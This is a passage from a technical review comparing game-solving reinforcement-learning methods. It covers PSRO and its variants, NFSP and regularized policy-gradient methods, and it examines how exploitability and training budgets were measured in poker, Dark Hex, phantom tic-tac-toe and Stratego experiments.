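On Kuhn and Leduc poker, Zhou and colleagues report exploitability similar to that of existing PSRO methods with less than a tenth of the games and a fiftieth of the running time. Each method learned 100 policies with 10,000 training games per policy, or one million games in total. PSRO also played 1,000 games for each of the 100 × 100 entries in its payoff table, which added ten million. The entire reduction in games comes from leaving out this table, which lowers the total from 11 million to one million.

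The saving therefore depends on how accurately PSRO estimates each entry. With 100 games per entry instead of 1,000, the table would take one million games, and omitting it would halve the total. Part of the reduction in running time also comes from training in parallel, which needs more processors at once.

Other papers treat the games for the table differently:

| Experiment | PSRO's games per table entry | PSRO's training per best response | Table included in the budget? |
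|---|---|---|---|
| NXDO, Leduc with 20 copies | 3,000 | 40,000–100,000 games | No |
| Anytime PSRO, Leduc | 3,000 | 100,000 games | No |
| Efficient PSRO, Kuhn and Leduc | 1,000 | 10,000 games | Yes |
| Global PSRO, 13-card Goofspiel | 120,000 steps per policy | 2.4 million steps | Yes |

In the Anytime PSRO experiment on Leduc, once each player has 33 policies, adding one more for each requires 67 new entries in PSRO's payoff table. At 3,000 games per entry, this takes 201,000 games, about as many as training the two new policies. NXDO and Anytime PSRO need no such table, so leaving these games out of the count understates their advantage over PSRO.

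### Training both players from the same games

The joint-experience method of Bighashdel and colleagues computes both players' best responses from the same recorded games, so it needs fewer games. Its basic version stalled on Leduc poker because it had too little data on rare moves.

The paper tests three remedies. The most cautious changes a player's behaviour only where the records contain enough examples and otherwise copies the current mixture. It improved on the basic version but still performed much worse than PSRO, even though the best threshold for "enough" was chosen in every round, which a user could not do in practice.

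The second remedy is exploration. Completely random moves helped most when players made them 10 percent of the time, and above 40 percent the results were worse than with no exploration. Having players try the best response they were currently learning worked better. When they did this half of the time, the method came close to PSRO's accuracy. This exploration adds data on moves that matter for the new response, and it also lets each player see early how the opponent is about to change.

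The third remedy returns to separate training every tenth round. Combined with targeted exploration, this hybrid appeared to match PSRO's accuracy on Leduc while using about 45 percent fewer games for best responses. Over 100 rounds, ordinary PSRO used two million of these games, the hybrid used about 1.1 million, and the joint method with targeted exploration used one million.

With two players, sharing games can save at most half of the training games. The saving would be larger with more players, since one set of games would replace a separate set for each player. But sharing does not reduce the number of games needed to fill the payoff table. If each entry took 1,000 games, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the table for 100 policies per player would need ten million games. Saving one million training games would reduce the total by only about 8 percent.

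In the poker experiments, Bighashdel and colleagues estimated the rules of the MDP from the recorded games and solved it by value iteration, without a neural network. They used deep reinforcement learning only in the chasing and pushing games with continuous movement. In those experiments, the version with targeted exploration again performed comparably to PSRO while using half as many training games, and the basic version performed worse.

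Researchers have also tried to reuse learning from earlier best-response training. Bighashdel and colleagues describe Mixed-Oracles, which trains against individual opponent policies and combines the resulting value estimates into a response to a mixture of those policies. The responses can be poor if the combination loses important information. In a random game with 120 strategies, Zhou and colleagues found that Mixed-Oracles ended up further from equilibrium than simple self-play, in which an agent trains only against itself. Another approach learns a model of the game and trains partly inside it, which reduces the number of real games needed only if the model is accurate enough.

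### Separating the algorithm from the learner

These experiments test an outer algorithm and a learner together, and changing the learner can change the comparison. McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO or its exact counterpart, double oracle, against versions of the anytime method on Leduc with three kinds of best response:

| Best response | Anytime method compared with PSRO or double oracle |
|---|---|
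| Exact | Better early on, about equal at the end |
| Tabular Q-learning | Better |
| Deep Q-learning | About equal, with smaller fluctuations |

The game and the basic outer algorithm are the same in all three rows. The Anytime PSRO paper also found that with tabular Q-learning, both methods ended up much more exploitable than CFR would be on Leduc, so better mixtures did not make up for weak best responses.

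Using the same learner for all methods makes a comparison fairer, but the learner may still suit one method better than another. For instance, NXDO depends on how well NFSP solves NXDO's restricted games, while PSRO can solve its payoff table almost exactly. If NFSP performs poorly, NXDO may look bad even though choosing a policy at every decision is a good idea.

In large games, a trained opponent can understate exploitability. For the Loss Game, McAleer and colleagues trained this opponent with the same settings and stopping rule that they used for best responses during NXDO and PSRO, so it is likely to miss the same weaknesses that those best responses missed. The size of the error may also differ between methods, because a strategy that switches policies at every decision could be harder for an agent to learn to exploit even if it is no closer to equilibrium.

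Estimates of population exploitability can also be too high if the procedure fails to find the least exploitable mixture. For 13-card Goofspiel, Zhang and colleagues used more training for the final estimates than during the runs, and did not count it towards the total training. This should reduce errors in both directions but does not bound them. Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, although true population exploitability cannot rise within a run.

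In Efficient PSRO's largest test, a game where two agents collect apples, Zhou and colleagues scored each method's final mixture against the policies that PSRO had learned, instead of estimating exploitability. A high score shows that a mixture beats those policies, but an opponent outside PSRO's population could still exploit it.

Exact measurements are possible in Leduc even when the best responses are learned. The results that NXDO leads with 20 copies of each action and that the hybrid joint-experience method matches PSRO therefore do not depend on a trained opponent finding every weakness.

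## Comparisons at equal training budget and results in very large games

Leduc poker has only 936 infostates, so a learning agent visits each one many times and can fine-tune its play there. In a much larger game, an agent mostly faces infostates it has never seen and has to generalise from similar ones. Success on Leduc is therefore weak evidence of success in large games. Results from large games have a different weakness, because they usually rely on a trained opponent to estimate exploitability.

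Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games with millions of infostates, and gave seven algorithms the same number of training steps in each game. General-purpose reinforcement-learning methods that don't train separate best responses outperformed both NFSP and PSRO.

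### Five games with millions of infostates

One of the games is a version of Liar's Dice in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns raising a bid on how many of the four dice show a certain face, until one challenges the other's bid.

The other four games use a board with nine cells, and the players cannot see each other's moves. Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn.

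Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact solvers on the four board games. The last two columns give exploitability after 512 iterations of fictitious play and of discounted CFR, a variant of CFR that gives less weight to early iterations.

| Game | Infostates | Positions | Exact fictitious play | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 236 million | – | – |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 |
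| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 0.193 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 0.287 | 0.0004 |

(The paper defines exploitability as the average of the two players' gains, but the formula for its software adds them up. The figures in this table could follow either convention.)

In three of the four games, fictitious play was about 190 to 800 times as exploitable as discounted CFR after the same number of iterations. Fictitious play used exact best responses, so poor training cannot explain the difference. An NFSP agent that imitated fictitious play perfectly would be just as slow.

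Dark Hex is the exception because the first player has a pure strategy that always wins. A solver that finds this strategy does not need to mix it with others.

### Seven algorithms with ten million steps each

The comparison included ESCHER, which approximates CFR with neural networks, and the original forms of NFSP and PSRO. The other four were policy-gradient methods, which train a network to output action probabilities and raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), phasic policy gradient (PPG) and magnetic mirror descent (MMD) are general-purpose, while R-NaD, which was used to train the Stratego program DeepNash, is more specialised.

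For each algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings, mostly by multiplying the default values by factors between ⅛ and 8. They trained each combination three times on every game, which took 5,250 runs. They then took the five best combinations for each algorithm and game and trained each ten more times, for another 1,750 runs. These extra runs matter because the best of 50 combinations may rank first partly by luck. Every run lasted ten million steps and used networks of the same size.

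PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability and were about level. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but were usually more exploitable, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. The ranking was similar when the trained strategies played each other.

PSRO was largely uncompetitive too. It did badly in abrupt Dark Hex and both versions of tic-tac-toe. In ordinary Dark Hex, it found an exact equilibrium in some runs but not others under several combinations of settings. This is probably because the first player has a winning strategy, and PSRO can finish as soon as a single training run happens to find it.

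None of the methods came close to solving all five games. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code, they estimated its exploitability after ten million steps at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. The worst possible value is 1.

They also tested whether PSRO would do better with longer training for each best response. It did worse:

| Game | Best tenth of settings, 125–8,000 games per response | Median | Best tenth, 2,500–160,000 games | Median |
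|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The "best tenth" columns give the exploitability that the best 10 percent of settings reached or beat. At least half of all settings produced strategies that were as exploitable as possible, or nearly so.

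Ten million steps is a small budget. If a game lasts ten steps and each best response takes 160,000 games, one round for both players takes 3.2 million steps, so the budget covers only three rounds. At the default of 1,000 games per best response, it covers 500 rounds, or only about 30 if it must also cover the payoff table at 1,000 games per entry. But 1,000 games are very few for learning a best response in a game with millions of infostates. In their PSRO experiments on 13-card Goofspiel, Zhang and colleagues used 2.4 million steps per response, and four such responses would use nearly the whole budget here.

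PSRO could therefore afford many weak best responses or a few better ones, and neither was enough.

### Learning without a separate best response

Policy-gradient methods avoid this trade-off because they never train a best response to completion. Each update needs only the latest batch of games to estimate which actions did well against the opponent's current policy, and it shifts some probability towards them. But both policies keep changing. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player leans towards Rock, the opponent shifts towards Paper, the first player then shifts towards Scissors, and the policies circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

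MMD stops the circling by adding two penalties. Its new policy is the π that maximizes

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here q(a) is the value of action a, averaged over the actions π would choose, and πₜ is the current policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, which usually plays every action equally often. The last term keeps each update small.

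The effect of the pull can be calculated for rock-paper-scissors when both players start close to the equilibrium and η is 0.1. Without the pull (α = 0), each update multiplies the distance to equilibrium by about 1.0017, so the policies slowly spiral outwards. With α = 0.1, the factor is about 0.992, so the policies spiral inwards and get ten times closer about every 280 updates. Because the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium, the agent needs neither an average over its past policies nor a population of them.

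Uniform play is the equilibrium in this example. In most games it is not, and the pull toward uniform play makes the policies settle away from the equilibrium, so α has to shrink during training. R-NaD instead updates the reference policy periodically.

PPO has counterparts to both penalties. It limits how far one update can change the policy, and it can add an entropy bonus, which rewards acting unpredictably. In experiments by Rudolph and colleagues, the best weights for this bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01, which suits single-agent problems, where acting randomly rarely helps. Earlier papers often reported PPO as a weak baseline for games with hidden information, and too small a bonus may be one reason.

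### How much the comparison settles

Rudolph and colleagues state that they have not shown policy gradients to be better in general. Four of their five games are very similar. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, out of dozens of variants, so their results are not direct evidence about XDO, Anytime PSRO or Global PSRO. They also did not tune choices such as the type of network or optimizer.

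The training budget may matter most. In preliminary experiments, the exploitability of every algorithm was still falling at ten million steps. PSRO in particular may need to run longer before its population becomes useful. In the Goofspiel experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary PSRO kept improving well beyond ten million steps. The comparison is therefore strong evidence about small budgets but much weaker about large ones.

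The starting points for tuning also favoured the policy-gradient methods somewhat. Their default entropy weight of 0.05 came from earlier work on MMD in games with hidden information, whereas many of NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc. Samuel Sokota, a co-author, had introduced MMD with other colleagues in 2023, and the team expected the competing methods to do worse. To let others check for bias, they published their code and the results of all 7,000 runs.

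### NFSP with newer learners

*BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), which presents a library of fast simulators for games with hidden information, reports results that at first seem to favor NFSP. The paper tests NFSP with its learner replaced by PPO or by PQN, a form of Q-learning designed for many simultaneous games. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, both new versions of NFSP were less exploitable after ten million samples than PPO or PQN alone, which tended to oscillate.

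The two papers' results probably differ because of the entropy bonus. The PPO settings that Reddi and colleagues list appear to give the bonus a weight of zero, and the rock-paper-scissors calculation predicts oscillation in that case. PQN has no such bonus either. Their experiment therefore shows that NFSP's averaging is better than no protection against cycling, but not that it is better than regularization.

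Kuhn and Leduc are also very small, and the new versions of NFSP still did not reach equilibrium on Leduc. In two-player Texas Hold'em, they usually failed to break even against ReBeL, a program that combines learning with CFR on small parts of the game. They had trained on twice as many samples as ReBeL, which used only two CFR iterations for each part and was probably far from its full strength. In Goofspiel, both versions struggled to beat a copy of the PPO version that had trained for half as long, so the second half of training brought little improvement in that matchup.

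### NFSP in full-size limit poker

Heinrich and Silver also tested the original NFSP in two-player limit Texas Hold'em against the three best programs from a 2014 competition, but they did not report its exploitability. They measured its results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750, and human experts typically win 40 to 60 at high-stakes online tables.

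| Opponent | NFSP's result |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 |

NFSP lost to all three, but by margins similar to those between programs in the top half of the competition. Its three opponents relied on expert knowledge about which poker hands to treat alike, while NFSP learned from the raw cards and bets, which was impressive in 2016.

The strategy in the table is a "greedy" version of the average policy that fictitious play would produce. Heinrich and Silver made it always take the average policy's most probable action. During training, the greedy version lost about 20 to SmooCT, whereas the average policy lost about 50. The greedy version was probably more exploitable because it never randomizes, even though it did better in these matches.

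In its largest test, the original NFSP paper also changed the algorithm's memory to give more weight to recent play, the same change that made NFSP's performance noisy on Leduc. That test therefore did not use the equal-weight average that the theory of fictitious play assumes.

### Training PSRO's responses in parallel

PSRO's reputation in Stratego comes from Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game with eight pieces per player instead of 40. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, considered ordinary PSRO too slow for a game of this size because each best response has to wait for the previous one. Their method trains several at once:

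1. Keep a set of finished policies, and arrange several unfinished ones in order. Each unfinished policy trains on its own processor.
2. Train the lowest unfinished policy against the restricted equilibrium of the finished policies, as in ordinary PSRO.
3. Train every higher policy against the restricted equilibrium of all the policies below it, finished or not. This opponent changes as the lower policies improve.
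4. When the lowest unfinished policy stops improving, freeze it and add it to the finished set. The next policy becomes the lowest, and a new one starts at the top.

A policy joins the finished set only after training against a fixed mixture of finished policies, so the method keeps PSRO's convergence guarantee. It saves time because each policy has already learned the basics of the game by the time its final opponent is ready, but it doesn't reduce the number of best responses. With three processors on Leduc, it reached an average exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler scheme in which all processors train against the same mixture.

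Other shortcuts can break the guarantee. Rectified PSRO, an earlier parallel method, trains each policy only against opponents it already beats or ties with. McAleer and colleagues (2020) add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that earns 0.4 against each of the others, so both players should always choose it. Starting from Rock, Rectified PSRO adds Paper and Scissors, then stops without adding the fourth move. Rock, for example, is then trained against an equal mixture of Rock and Scissors, against which Rock earns 0.5 and the fourth move only 0.4.

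In Barrage Stratego, after 820,000 training games, Pipeline PSRO won an average of 71 percent of its games against the four available programs, with win rates ranging from 65 to 81 percent. Each new best response also gained less than earlier ones, which suggests exploitability was falling. But the test was not demanding, since the paper describes existing Barrage programs as unable to beat even intermediate human players.

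### StarCraft and Stratego

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, reached the level of the best human players in 2019. It first imitated human games and then trained in a league, a growing collection of current and past agents that play one another. Some of these agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others.

AlphaStar's league resembles PSRO's population, but sources disagree about how to classify it. Zhang and Sandholm count AlphaStar as a success for variants of double oracle, and Rudolph and colleagues list it among descendants of fictitious play. McAleer and colleagues (2020) describe it as a form of self-play that is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. AlphaStar is good evidence that training against a varied population can work in a huge game, but it does not show how many best responses PSRO would need there.

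In full Stratego, the strongest programs do not train best responses. DeepMind's DeepNash learned by self-play with R-NaD. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe its record as mixed. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on a website in 2022, but most of the top players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced. This account comes from the makers of a rival program, Ataraxos.

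Ataraxos also learns by regularized policy-gradient self-play. It begins with strong regularization and large updates and reduces both during training. Sokota and colleagues found that if they weakened the regularization too quickly, the policy improved fast at first but then became too predictable, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. During a match, the program also searches ahead before each move.

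In a 20-game series, Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. Such a series tests exploitability better than single games against strangers do, although one person may still miss many weaknesses in 20 games.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
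|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The same approach produced a program for Barrage Stratego. Even without search, its policy network won all three of its 50-game series against top-ranked human players, with 26 wins to 21 in the closest. These players were far stronger opponents than the programs Pipeline PSRO had beaten.

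A similar method worked in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four GPUs, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

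These results show that superhuman play in very large games does not require separate best responses, but not that PSRO would have failed with the same resources. The programs differ in their networks, simulators, budgets and years of development, and Ataraxos also benefits from search. Only a controlled comparison like that of Rudolph and colleagues isolates the effect of the training method, and their games are far smaller than Stratego.

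### Tens of rounds in practice, exponentially many in the worst case

Zhang and Sandholm remark that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, citing Barrage Stratego and StarCraft as successes. This is compatible with their exponential worst cases, partly because the two claims are based on different measures.

A strategy can beat every opponent it meets and still be highly exploitable. In the bigger-number game with 1,048,576 numbers, double oracle starting from 0 reaches 299 in its 300th round. Naming 299 beats every smaller number, but it is as exploitable as the first round's strategy because an opponent who names 300 always wins. Pipeline PSRO's wins over weak Barrage programs and DeepNash's 42 wins on a website therefore don't rule out high exploitability.

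In the more natural games of Rudolph and colleagues, PSRO's default settings allowed about 30 to 500 rounds by the estimate above, which is the range in Zhang and Sandholm's remark. Most of the resulting strategies were still about as exploitable as possible, so completing tens or hundreds of rounds does not guarantee low exploitability. Poorly trained best responses may be the main cause, so these results do not confirm that the theorems' worst cases occur in ordinary games.

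Learned best responses can also help. McAleer and colleagues (2020) proved that in symmetric games, if PSRO's population still lacks some of the pure strategies that an equilibrium uses, at least one of the missing strategies does no worse than draw against the current restricted equilibrium. An exact oracle may not return that strategy, because some other strategy earns more. A learner that accepts any response that doesn't lose might find it.

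In the bigger-number game, for example, a learner that stopped at the first winning number it found could skip most of the intermediate numbers. However, the theorem proves only that a useful response exists, and a learner may well return a useless one.

The successful systems also differed from the algorithms analysed in the proofs. Pipeline PSRO started training its responses early, AlphaStar learned from human games, and the poker version of NFSP gave more weight to recent play. Their speed is therefore only indirect evidence about the speed of plain double oracle or fictitious play.

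Published results probably also overrepresent successful runs, since a team whose PSRO agent was still losing after a thousand rounds would have little reason to write a paper about it. The size of this bias is hard to judge because teams rarely report abandoned runs.

Even the favourable count can require a lot of training. If each best response takes 2.4 million steps, as in 13-card Goofspiel, 100 rounds for two players take 480 million steps, not counting the games played for the payoff table. That is 48 times the budget each algorithm had in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues.
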